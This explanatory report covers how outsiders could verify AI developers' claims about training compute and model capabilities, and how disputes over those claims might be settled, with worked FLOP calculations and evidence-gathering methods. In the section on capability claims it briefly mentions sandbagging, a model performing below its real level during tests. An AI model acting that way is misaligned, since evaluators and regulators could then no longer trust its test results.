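# Verifying AI Developers' Compute and Capability Claims, and Settling Disputes over Them

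## What is claimed, who checks it and who can rule on it

Developers of advanced AI models, meaning the private companies that train or deploy them, make claims that outsiders can rarely check. A developer may state how much computing a training run took, what its chips were doing last quarter, or that its newest model cannot help an amateur make a pathogen. Some of these claims go to regulators, because legal duties depend on them. Others appear in documents published with a new model, in contracts, in offers to investors and in advertisements. Somebody has to find out whether a claim is true, and somebody has to settle the dispute if the developer disagrees with the finding.

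Users, policymakers, investors and insurers act on these statements, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which reports that some insurers exclude AI-related harms altogether because the risks are too poorly understood. Businesses that build products on another developer's model depend on that developer for facts they cannot collect themselves. Competitors also have an interest, since a company that secretly breaks an industry rule gains an advantage over those that keep it. Governments do too. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) gives the example of a state that wants credible evidence that a rival's civilian AI chips are not being used for military work.

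### The basic terms

Compute is the computing work that AI chips do. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication, or in chip-hours. For example, 100 chips running for 10 hours make 1,000 chip-hours. FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a model of national competition over AI, compares FLOP to a stock and FLOPS to a flow. A machine that sustains one petaFLOPS (a quadrillion operations per second) for a day does 86,400 petaFLOP of work.

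Usage varies, and the variation can mislead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by Yoshua Bengio and a large group of researchers, uses "compute" for the chips, software and data centres themselves. A developer that "has" a great deal of compute in that sense may have used little of it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) keeps work done over a period apart from the capacity available at one moment, and gives a formula for the work:

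compute (FLOP) = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice. If 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, run for 30 days (2,592,000 seconds) at 40 per cent utilisation, they perform about 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total.

During training, a model learns from data as the developer's software repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Inference is the use of the model afterwards. A developer may spend three months training a model, and chips then perform inference every time a customer asks it to summarise a contract. Even an accurate figure for training compute leaves out the compute used for inference.

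A capability is a task that a model can perform at a given level of performance under given conditions. For example, a model may be able to repair a software fault when it can run the code and try ten times, but not when it has one attempt and no tools. A harness is the software that manages a model's tools, memory and attempts in a test. Elicitation is everything done to bring out what the model can do, including prompting, tools and further training.

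A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as 500 software bugs with an automatic test for each fix. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses a model, a system or the organisation behind it. One example is an uplift study, which compares people who attempt a task with a model's help to people who have only, say, a web search. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk.

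In an audit, a qualified party examines a company's records, technology and statements to assure others that the information is accurate or that the company meets a standard. An auditor might check a developer's logs to see whether it ran every safety test it promised in its published policy. Verification is narrower and means confirming one specific claim, such as the training compute figure that Brundage and colleagues give as an example.

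### Five kinds of claim

| Kind | Example | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | "This run stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP." | Records of more chips, longer hours or higher utilisation than the developer declared |
| Use | "Sixty per cent of our chips' work served customers." | Logs with a different division between customers and the company's own research |
| Absence | "We trained no larger model." | One undeclared run |
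| Ability | "The model can repair this class of software fault." | Repeated failure under the conditions stated |
| Inability | "The model cannot guide a novice to a nerve agent." | One success under the conditions stated |

Claims about the amount and use of compute are probably the easiest to check. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists the amount of compute, and its division between training and inference, among the things that outsiders could verify now or in the near future. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies track how their compute divides between training, experiments, internal inference and outside customers. It says they probably keep close records already, for cost control and planning, but that sorting the work into categories would be difficult. For example, a coding agent that helps the developer's own engineers performs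 inference, just as a customer's chatbot does, but its output goes into the next model. A developer could therefore truthfully state that most of its chips do inference and still mislead readers about how much compute it uses for research.

It is much harder to establish that a developer has no undeclared runs, because good evidence about the declared runs doesn't show whether there were others. A reviewer would need an inventory of all the developer's chips and a record of how they were used over time. Compute accounting means adding up all declared workloads and comparing the total with what the chips could have done. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) examined existing regimes, including those of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom, and found that none had an independent technical means of confirming a reported training figure or of confirming that developers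 had disclosed every relevant run.

Absence claims became a practical concern in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly and proposed embedding evaluators in the companies to verify the slowdown. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, points out that auditors would have to confirm that the slowdown is real, although no standard exists for what a rigorous audit involves. To do so, they would have to confirm that certain work did not happen anywhere in the company.

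The two capability claims differ in a similar way. One clean demonstration is strong evidence that a model has an ability, but a failed test is weaker evidence that it lacks one. The testers may not have brought the ability out, or the model may have performed below its real level, which researchers call sandbagging. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers released models with additional safeguards after they could not rule out that the models would help novices to develop biological weapons. These developers had full access to their own models and a strong commercial reason to show that the models lacked this ability.

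### Why publication does not settle a claim

Developers will not publish much of their evidence, and should not publish some of it, so full publication is not a workable remedy. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold parts of their analysis of how someone might misuse a model for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, because the analysis could help someone do so. Harack observes that companies fear losing the insights their competitive position depends on, while states fear that other states will find weaknesses in their industrial or military systems. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even the location or capacity of a country's computing may reveal strategic information.

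The people who test models also need to keep some material secret. A developer that knows the questions in advance can train its model to pass the test without changing the behaviour the test was meant to detect, so full publication by both sides would make some of the evidence unreliable. A test of knowledge about biological weapons may also contain dangerous information.

Developers tend not to publish the details that would decide a dispute. According to Brundage and colleagues, public information rarely includes the precise conditions of an evaluation or shows whether someone softened or withheld an unfavourable result. Experts would need to interpret even complete documents. The UN Scientific Advisory Board concludes that self-reporting does not remove the need for outside checks.

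An outsider who wants to check a claim must usually see confidential material, and the public must then trust the outsider. According to Harack, developers now mostly give evaluators "black box" access, which lets them question a model and read its replies but not inspect its training data, algorithms or weights. That may be enough to confirm an ability, but it is almost no help in checking a claim about compute, because evaluators cannot reliably learn from a model's replies how many chips were used to train it, or whether the developer trained a larger model elsewhere.

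### Measuring, judging, deciding and compelling

Oversight covers at least four jobs. Measuring produces a number or an observation, such as a training run's total of 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Judging compares the measurement with a standard, such as a legal limit. Deciding a dispute means hearing the parties and giving a binding answer. Compelling means making a party do something, such as hand over its logs, withdraw a statement or stop a run. A reviewer examines evidence and reports findings but cannot impose a result. An adjudicator's decision legally binds the parties, although a court or government agency may have to enforce it.

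The UK's AI Security Institute can measure AI models and judge their safety, but it cannot enforce its judgments. It tests new models before their release. Brundage and colleagues report that testing by the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, identified safety problems that developers then addressed before launch. Finding a safety problem requires both a measurement and a view of what is acceptable, and the developers evidently took the institute's view seriously. But they made the changes by choice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the institute tests models by agreement with the developers and not under a statute. It therefore cannot issue a binding ruling against a developer that disputes a finding, or hold back a model whose developer declines to fix a problem.

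Technical research on verification mostly concerns measurement. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes a way to record the data passing in and out of a group of AI chips, distinguishes whether a developer has described its workloads accurately from whether those workloads comply with a rule. Its method supplies raw evidence for both questions but leaves the choice of rule to others. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of technical checks for international agreements, likewise leaves out the institution that would resolve disputes and penalise violations. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) instead proposes a panel that would judge without measuring anything. It would read AI companies' answers about who controls their systems and state publicly whether the answers hold up, but it would have no power to stop anyone.

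### Four kinds of dispute

Some disputes are about facts. In the run of 10,000 chips described above, 40 per cent utilisation gives a total just over 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. At 38 per cent, the total is 9.85 × 10²⁴, just under that level. Two parties could therefore agree on the chips, the dates and the law but disagree about whether the run reached the threshold, and better records would settle the dispute.

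Better records do not settle a dispute about method. Kelley Drye's *NAD Addresses Whether Advertisers Can Use AI To Substantiate Claims* (2026) describes a case between two hearing-aid makers, Starkey and Sonova, before the National Advertising Division (NAD), a US advertising self-regulatory body. Starkey had put its own and rival hearing aids on a dummy head, recorded their output in noisy surroundings, and counted how many words Whisper, a speech-to-text program, recognised. It then advertised an advantage of up to 6.5 decibels over all major brands. Sonova objected that Starkey had used software in place of human listeners. NAD found nothing in the record to show that Whisper's results match what hearing-aid wearers experience, and recommended that Starkey discontinue the claims. It also noted that four of the five rival brands had updated their main models by the time of the challenge.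 Both objections also apply to AI benchmarks, where a score may not reflect performance on real work and the competing models change every few months.

Other disputes concern the meaning of a rule. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of governance at the inference stage, cites research by Pistillo and Villalobos on ways to produce a highly capable model while staying below a training-compute threshold, such as reusing components of existing models. If a developer does this, the parties may agree on how much compute was used but disagree on whether the compute that went into the old components counts towards the new model's total. That depends on how the rule defines a training run, so they cannot settle it with meters or logs.

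Finally, parties may agree that a claim was false but disagree about what should follow. The outcome depends heavily on which body handles the complaint. Starkey received a recommendation and agreed to modify or discontinue the claims, according to Legal 500's *NAD's AI-washing Cases Remind Advertisers To Qualify Performance Claims* (2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American regulator of investment markets, brought a case against GenesisAI, a start-up that ran a purported marketplace for AI models, over alleged misstatements to investors. Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026) reports that the company and its former chief executive accepted a permanent injunction in a federal court, and that he agreed to pay a civil penalty of $50,000, among other sums.

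### The missing tribunal

As of December 2026, no tribunal dedicated to claims about AI compute or capability appears to exist, though the evidence for this is indirect. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) describe the adjudication bodies around independent AI evaluation as "nascent". They propose an arbitration authority to make final and binding decisions on access to information, and a separate expert panel for contested findings, which suggests that they knew of no body already doing this work. They also list eight enacted or proposed American measures on AI verification. The provisions they describe cover licensed verifiers, audits, a register of auditors and a feasibility study, but none sets up a body to decide disputes. The White House accord of September 2026, which *Trump, Six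 AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary, provides for audits and board oversight.

Private arbitration could in principle hear such a case. However, Eftekhar (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence Disputes in Investment Treaty Arbitrations* that most arbitration practitioners think of AI as a tool for conducting proceedings, and that disputes where the contested facts are about AI itself have received far less attention.

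NAD can already review a developer's advertisements, and the SEC and private investors can sue over a false statement that induced someone to invest. The SEC brought no actions focused on AI claims in the first half of 2026, then announced three in August and September. Two concerned trading platforms that, according to the SEC, did not exist, and the third was the GenesisAI case. None required a court to decide whether a reported compute figure was right or what a working model could do.

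## Stating a compute claim so that it can be tested

Suppose a developer announces that a training run "stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP" and a regulator doubts it. Nobody can test this claim as worded, because two honest engineers could count the same run and reach different totals. They might disagree about when the run began, whether work lost in a crash counts, or whether to include the computing used to produce the training data. The developer has to specify these points in the claim before anyone checks it.

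The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) probably contain the most detailed official rules. They do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

### What the claim must fix

A claim should give a date as well as the model's name. Under the guidelines, a model starts with its large pre-training run, the long first stage of learning from a huge body of general data. Any further work the same developer does on it counts as part of the same model, even after release, so a total that was accurate in March may be too low by October. The claim should also state whether the figure is a forecast or a record. The Commission expects developers to estimate the total before pre-training starts. If the estimate meets the threshold, the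 developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. If it falls short, the developer must keep monitoring its compute.

Compute is reported in FLOP, to two significant figures, and every operation counts equally whatever its numerical precision (the number of bits the chip uses for each number). Nvidia's widely used H100 chip has a peak speed roughly twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can therefore perform many more operations in the same number of chip-hours, and a claim stated only in chip-hours would not show the increase.

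The chips in scope should include those the developer rents or borrows. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) treats companies in a formal partnership as one developer, so that they cannot divide a project between them and each stay under a limit. It also counts compute a developer buys indirectly, for example by paying to query another company's model. If the supplier won't disclose the amount, it allows an estimate based on the market price of compute.

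Finally, the parties need a tolerance for error and a rule about who must prove what. The European Commission requires a developer whose model exceeds the threshold to supply the evidence if it argues that the model is not among the most advanced. If a developer reports a total below the threshold and the Commission disagrees, the Commission would presumably have to show that the total was higher. A private contract could instead require the developer to prove its figure, since the developer holds the records.

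### Two ways to estimate the total

One method starts from the design of the model:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, mostly its weights. Tokens are the pieces of text, often words or parts of words, that the model reads in training. For each token, running the model forwards to make a prediction takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. The European Commission applies the formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, and gets 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

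The shortcut suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters on each token, so entering the full parameter count overstates the compute. The formula also leaves out operations that grow with the length of text the model reads at once, which can matter when training on very long documents.

The other method is hardware-based and uses the formula from the first section: chips × peak speed × utilisation × time. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results. Utilisation is the least reliable input. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer reported 370,000 hours on H100 chips, and the Commission assumed 50 per cent utilisation to reach 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. At 40 per cent, the result would have been about 5.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

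*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends that developers report both estimates. The two draw on different records. A large difference between them may indicate that a developer has broken the rules, but it may also have an innocent cause.

### A dispute over 20 per cent

A developer declares that its dense model has 100 billion parameters and that it trained the model on 16 trillion tokens. The first formula gives

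6 × 10¹¹ × 1.6 × 10¹³ = 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

just under the EU threshold of 10²⁵. A reviewer then obtains the logs, which show 12,000 H100 chips running for 28 days (2,419,200 seconds) at 40 per cent of a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The second formula gives

12,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 × 2,419,200 ≈ 1.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The hardware estimate is about 20 per cent higher, which puts it above the threshold. The developer may have understated its figures. Training on 19.1 trillion tokens instead of 16 trillion would account for the gap, and so would having 120 billion parameters instead of 100 billion. But the developer could also have told the truth.

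One possible reason for the gap is recomputation. When the chips work backwards through the model, they need intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing all of these takes a lot of memory, so engineers often discard some and calculate them again. The chips perform these extra operations, but the first formula does not include them. Repeating the entire forward pass would add 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and repeating about 59 per cent of it would be enough to close the gap. The European Commission excludes this kind of recomputation, so if it explains the gap, the developer's figure is right and the model stays under the threshold.

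Restarts have a similar effect. When chips fail during a long run, the developer goes back to the last saved copy of the model and repeats the work done since. The logs include both attempts, but the token count includes each token only once. Restarts would explain the whole gap only if the developer had lost and repeated about 4.6 of the 28 days' work. That is a lot, but a smaller loss could explain part of the gap and recomputation the rest.

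The guidelines don't cover restarts, and their general principles support either counting or excluding the compute lost in a crash. Developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, which favors excluding it, because the lost updates are no longer in the model. But the Commission counts the compute used to produce synthetic data (training data that a model generated) even when the developer discards most of that data, which favors counting it. A developer and a regulator could therefore agree on every entry in the log and still need somebody to decide whether the lost compute counts.

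The parties may also mean different things by "40 per cent utilisation". One common measure counts everything the chips calculate, including recomputation. Another counts only the operations that the model's design requires. If recomputation explains the whole gap, the same run has 40 per cent utilisation on the first measure and about 33 per cent on the second. If the 40 per cent already excludes recomputation, the developer needs another explanation for the gap. Some monitoring software reports a third number, the share of time a chip was active. That number can be close to 100 per cent while the chip runs far below its peak speed. Putting 95 per cent into the formula would give 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is far too high. The guidelines call for "the average percentage of GPU utilisation" (a GPU is the usual type of AI chip) without specifying which measure to use.

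The period matters for the same reason. If the 40 per cent applies only to time spent training, but the 28 days include time when the chips were idle, the formula overstates the work. About 23.4 days of actual training would produce the developer's total.

The official tolerance does not resolve this dispute. The European Commission accepts any estimation method if, in the developer's best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. For a report of 9.6 × 10²⁴, the range is 6.7 × 10²⁴ to 1.25 × 10²⁵, which includes the reviewer's figure. The developer's estimate may therefore be acceptable even though the actual total was over the threshold. Any estimate between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ leaves it similarly unclear whether the total was over the threshold. The margin is reasonable for a forecast made before training, but a regulator or a contract could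 require a narrower one after the run.

The developer could have avoided most of the argument with a fuller statement, such as "This model took 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, within 5 per cent, from the start of pre-training until release. The figure covers all our own and rented chips. It excludes recomputation and 0.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of work repeated after crashes." A reviewer could check each part of this against the logs. Casper and colleagues propose a similar itemised report, which auditors can inspect and in which the developer justifies each estimate and exemption.

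### Which work counts

The example so far covers a single training run, but developers do much of the work that improves a model outside that run. The Commission counts compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with listed exceptions. Casper and colleagues start from all the compute the developer used on the project and allow fewer exceptions, because they expect developers to move work into whatever category the rules exempt.

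| Activity | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Counts |
| Generating public synthetic data | Does not count | Does not count if obtained free from others |
| Reinforcement learning | Not named, but updates to the model count | Counts under the general rule |
| Failed experiments | Do not count if they only taught the researchers something | Count if they were part of the model's development |
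| Training a "teacher" model for distillation | Does not count | Counts |
| Recomputation | Does not count | Counts |
| Testing the model | Does not count | Counts, unless its only purpose is to reduce risks to society |

The compute used to generate synthetic data could decide the dispute on its own. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. Generating a token requires only a forward pass, or about two operations per parameter. If the 100-billion-parameter model generated 2 trillion tokens of private training data, that would add 4 × 10²³ FLOP and bring the declared total from 9.6 × 10²⁴ to exactly 10²⁵, so one more token would put it over the threshold. The first formula would leave out nearly all of this compute if the developer trained on only a small part of the data.

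Reinforcement learning raises the same problem. The model attempts many tasks, and the developer's software adjusts the model's parameters to favour successful attempts. Compute used for the adjustments clearly counts under the guidelines. Compute used for the attempts probably counts too, since they contribute to the model's capabilities and resemble private synthetic data, but the guidelines do not address them directly. The guidelines do exempt the training of reward models, the separate models that score the attempts. The amount of compute involved can be large. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, devoted about 20 per cent of the compute for its R1 model to the stages after pre-training.

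Failed runs are harder to classify. The Commission exempts research that helps only through what people learn from it, and synthetic-data experiments whose results the developer discards. If a developer trains five versions of a model and releases the best, the other four resemble both the discarded samples, which count, and the failed experiments, which do not. Casper and colleagues would count all five, and they criticise the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, for recommending that developers leave out discarded branches and recomputation.

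The two sets of rules differ most on distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the output of a stronger "teacher". A developer could use 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a teacher that it never releases, then train a student with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the Commission's rules, the teacher's training doesn't count toward the student's total, although the compute used to generate private training data with the teacher presumably does. Casper and colleagues object that such a total is misleading. They cite DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek reported as costing less than $6 million to develop, and say this figure left out the cost of R1, the model from which V3 learned through distillation.

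The European Commission is stricter about reused parameters. If a developer merges existing models or starts a new one from an old model's weights, the compute that produced those weights counts. This partly answers the first section's question about developers that stay below a threshold by reusing components, since the old compute counts if the developer copies the weights but not if it distils them. Casper and colleagues would generally exempt open models that a developer obtains free from others. To stop a developer from publishing a half-finished model and then restarting the compute count from zero, they suggest counting anything the same developer released within the previous six months or so.

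A company that modifies another company's model takes on a developer's legal duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the dispute, a third of the declared total is 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the modifying company doesn't know the original total and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model that poses systemic risk in the legal sense, and a third of 10²³ FLOP for one that does not. The result of the dispute could therefore change that company's limit by a factor of 100.

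A technical standard could settle many of these questions, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) notes that by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested one for general-purpose models.

### The EU and California thresholds

EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP matches the most advanced models, so its developer must assess and reduce systemic risks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

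The tenfold difference is large in practice, since the 12,000 chips in the dispute would need about eight months at the same pace to reach 10²⁶. Both parties' figures are far below that level, so a disagreement that determines the developer's duties in Europe would not affect whether California's law covers the model.

The two laws also have different rules for counting compute. California's includes integer operations as well as floating-point ones. Its definition expressly covers fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset), reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but does not mention synthetic data or distillation. A total calculated for the Commission may therefore be wrong in California.

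Erben and colleagues recommend that the EU raise its threshold to 10²⁶, because the present one covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. The Commission can change the threshold without a new act of parliament. A review was among its priorities for 2026, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. The threshold does not appear to have changed since.

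### Is training compute still worth measuring?

Critics of compute thresholds argue that training compute is becoming a less reliable indicator of what a model can do. Erben and colleagues accept much of this. They cite data on 231 language models in which those with larger training runs tended to predict the next token better. The link is weaker for average performance across many practical tasks, and compute does not reliably predict performance on any single task. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Some recent models improve their answers by using more compute at inference, which a training total leaves out.

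Defenders reply that a regulator needs a way to decide which models to examine. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, whereas a capability test requires a finished model. Outsiders can also check compute without seeing the model's design. Erben and colleagues would use the threshold to select the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny. The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy", and EU law allows exceptions. A developer above the threshold can present benchmark results to argue that its model is not among the most advanced, although its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

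This is a good defence of compute as a first filter, but it works better for models the filter wrongly catches than for those it misses. A developer above the threshold has the evidence and a strong reason to argue that its model should be exempt. If a very capable model falls below the threshold, its developer has no duty to notify anyone on the basis of compute, so the regulator must find the model some other way. More efficient training and heavier use of inference will probably make such cases more common.

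Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. That could expose false reports, but it relies on the same weakening link between compute and performance. A developer that found a more efficient method would look just like one that hid part of its training. Casper and colleagues would add a separate threshold for development cost, which would catch some projects that use little compute. For example, paying experts to write training data costs a great deal but requires almost no compute.

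## Gathering the evidence for a compute claim

Once a developer has stated its claim precisely, a reviewer needs evidence that does not rest entirely on the developer's word. In the dispute over the model declared at 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the reviewer relied on logs of 12,000 chips running for 28 days. But the developer's software wrote those logs, and they covered only the chips the developer had disclosed.

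*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, gives a verifier two tasks. The verifier must confirm that the declared work was what the developer said it was, and rule out undeclared work in both known and hidden data centres. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) makes the same division for audits of AI companies.

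### Compute accounting

Compute accounting brings both tasks into one calculation. The reviewer takes these steps:

1. Count every AI chip that the developer owned, rented or borrowed during the period.
2. Multiply the number of chips by the hours in the period to get the capacity in chip-hours.
3. List every declared workload with the chip-hours it used, and all the time when chips were idle or broken.
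4. Check a random sample of the entries.
5. Subtract the declared total from the capacity and work out how much computing the remainder could have done.

Suppose a developer declares 50,000 H100 chips for a 90-day quarter, or 2,160 hours.

| Entry | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Capacity | 108.0 |
| Serving customers | 54.0 |
| Training runs | 27.0 |
| Experiments | 16.2 |
| Idle or under repair | 8.4 |
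| Unexplained | 2.4 |

At 40 per cent of the H100's 16-bit peak speed, the unexplained 2.4 million chip-hours could have produced about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about a third of the EU threshold of 10²⁵. Even at full peak speed they could have produced only 8.5 × 10²⁴, which is still too little for a run at the threshold. But 8-bit arithmetic doubles the theoretical maximum to 1.7 × 10²⁵, so the reviewer needs a realistic limit on utilisation. The reviewer should also carry the unexplained chip-hours forward, because three such quarters would add up to just over 10²⁵ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation.

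Now suppose the developer has 55,000 chips and listed only 50,000. The table looks the same, but the 5,000 unlisted chips could have performed about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The reviewer could check every entry without discovering these chips. To prove that a large run did not happen, the developer therefore has to account for all its chips.

A full count may be feasible because only a small number of companies have large amounts of compute, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board points out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips, hidden sites may be hard to detect, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run across several sites. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian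 Surveillance State* describes such a system under Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections, and owners would need permission to resell chips. The article compares this to American rules on addictive medicines, which also require factories and pharmacies to register.

### Records that already exist

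Purchase records are the least intrusive evidence. Invoices and delivery notes show the minimum number of chips the developer bought, and the reviewer can compare them with the manufacturer's sales records to find omissions. Purchase records reveal prices, suppliers and expansion plans, but not how a model works. Reviewers could use them today, although they leave out rented chips and may miss chips that passed through resellers.

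New American export rules should produce more of these records. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes the Commerce Department's rule of 16 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. If a data centre does not answer questions about its customers, the government treats it as potentially in violation. Outside estimates are still rough. In April, ChinaTalk estimated that China got more than a third of its compute by renting chips abroad, but in November, using a new model, it put the share at about a fifth.

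Electricity records can be used to estimate the maximum number of chips a site could have been running. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, needs 1.4 kilowatts, a site that never draws more than 70 megawatts cannot run more than 50,000 chips at full power. Utilities already keep these records. They reveal the size of a site, which a government may consider sensitive, but they are little help in determining what the chips were used for, since training models and serving customers both use a lot of electricity.

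The reviewer needs scheduler logs to fill in the rest of the table. A scheduler is the program that assigns jobs to chips, and its logs can show who ran each job, on which chips and for how long. Unlike the electricity records, they also reveal details such as the names of unannounced projects and the amount of compute used for each line of research. Developers probably have most of this information already, but the logs show only what the developer recorded. OpenAI's *Improving verifiability in AI development*, an early set of proposals, called for standard requirements for audit trails in safety-critical uses of AI. It also suggested that an AI lab measure the compute used in a single project in great detail and report what it learned.

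A cloud provider's records are more independent than the developer's own, because another company keeps them. The provider has to know how many chips each customer used, and for how long, to bill them, but it does not need to see their models or data. Seferis and Fist conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that providers could probably also detect developers that split up their workloads to avoid regulation. A reviewer could use billing records now, with the customer's permission or a legal power to demand them. These records do not cover work a developer does in its own data centres, and they are less independent when the provider owns part of the developer.

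### Inspecting the site

Inspectors can check that the chips on the invoices are in the building. Scher and Thiergart describe visits in which inspectors count the chips and set up cameras to confirm that none leave. These visits need no new technology, so they could start immediately if the owner let the inspectors in. The inspectors would see how the developer arranges, connects and cools its machines, which competitors might want to know, but they would not need to see code or data.

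The count is strong evidence about the sites that inspectors visit, but it can't show what the chips calculated. Staff interviews and whistleblower protection programmes can fill part of this gap, because employees may know about undeclared work that no document mentions. Baker and colleagues consider both measures relatively simple to set up, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal those people are and how well they can lie.

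### Re-running a random sample

A reviewer can test a log entry by re-running a segment of training. The reviewer starts with the model's weights from the beginning of the segment, runs the same code on the same data, and compares the resulting weights with the ones the developer saved. A match is good evidence that the developer described the segment correctly.

A cryptographic commitment prevents the developer from rewriting its records after it learns which segments the reviewer has chosen. It uses a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Even a slight change to the file changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that produces the same string.

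Each day, the developer adds random characters to each segment's records, so that nobody can guess the contents, and hashes them. It then combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until only one hash remains. It gives that hash to the reviewer, who learns nothing about the training from it.

Later, the reviewer picks segments at random. The developer reveals the records for those segments only, and the intermediate hashes linking each one to the final hash. For a million segments, this takes about 20 intermediate hashes per segment. If the developer has changed a record, the hashes will not match. The commitment does not prove that the record was originally true, so the reviewer still has to re-run the segment.

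Suppose the developer has misreported 1 per cent of its segments. Each random choice has a 99 per cent chance of landing on an honest one, so the probability that 300 choices include at least one false segment is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent.

This result depends heavily on the share of segments that are false, and barely on the total number. If the developer has misreported only 0.1 per cent of segments, 300 re-runs have a 26 per cent chance of including a false one, and the reviewer would need about 3,000 re-runs to raise that chance to 95 per cent.

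The calculation assumes that the developer committed to its records before the reviewer chose the segments, and that it could not predict or influence the choice. It also assumes that the segments are equal in size. If they are not, the reviewer should choose each one with probability proportional to its chip-hours. Most importantly, the sample covers only segments on the developer's list.

The 95 per cent figure also assumes that re-running false segments always exposes them. If re-running exposes only half of them, the probability falls to 78 per cent. Honest segments may fail too, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. If 1 per cent of honest segments fail, the reviewer should expect about three false alarms in 300 segments, the same as the number of false segments expected in the example. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a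 forum post about verification between states, recommends testing for typical false alarms beforehand. It also recommends that the parties agree on a series of further disclosures, to continue until each mismatch is attributed to either technical error or malice.

Re-running can take a lot of compute. If the developer in the dispute saved its model once an hour, the 28-day run would have 672 segments, and repeating 300 of them would take about 45 per cent of the original compute. With 10,000 segments of about four minutes each, 300 re-runs would take only 3 per cent. However, the developer would have to store 10,000 copies of the model, and each copy of a 100-billion-parameter model, including the extra values needed to resume training, takes up more than a terabyte.

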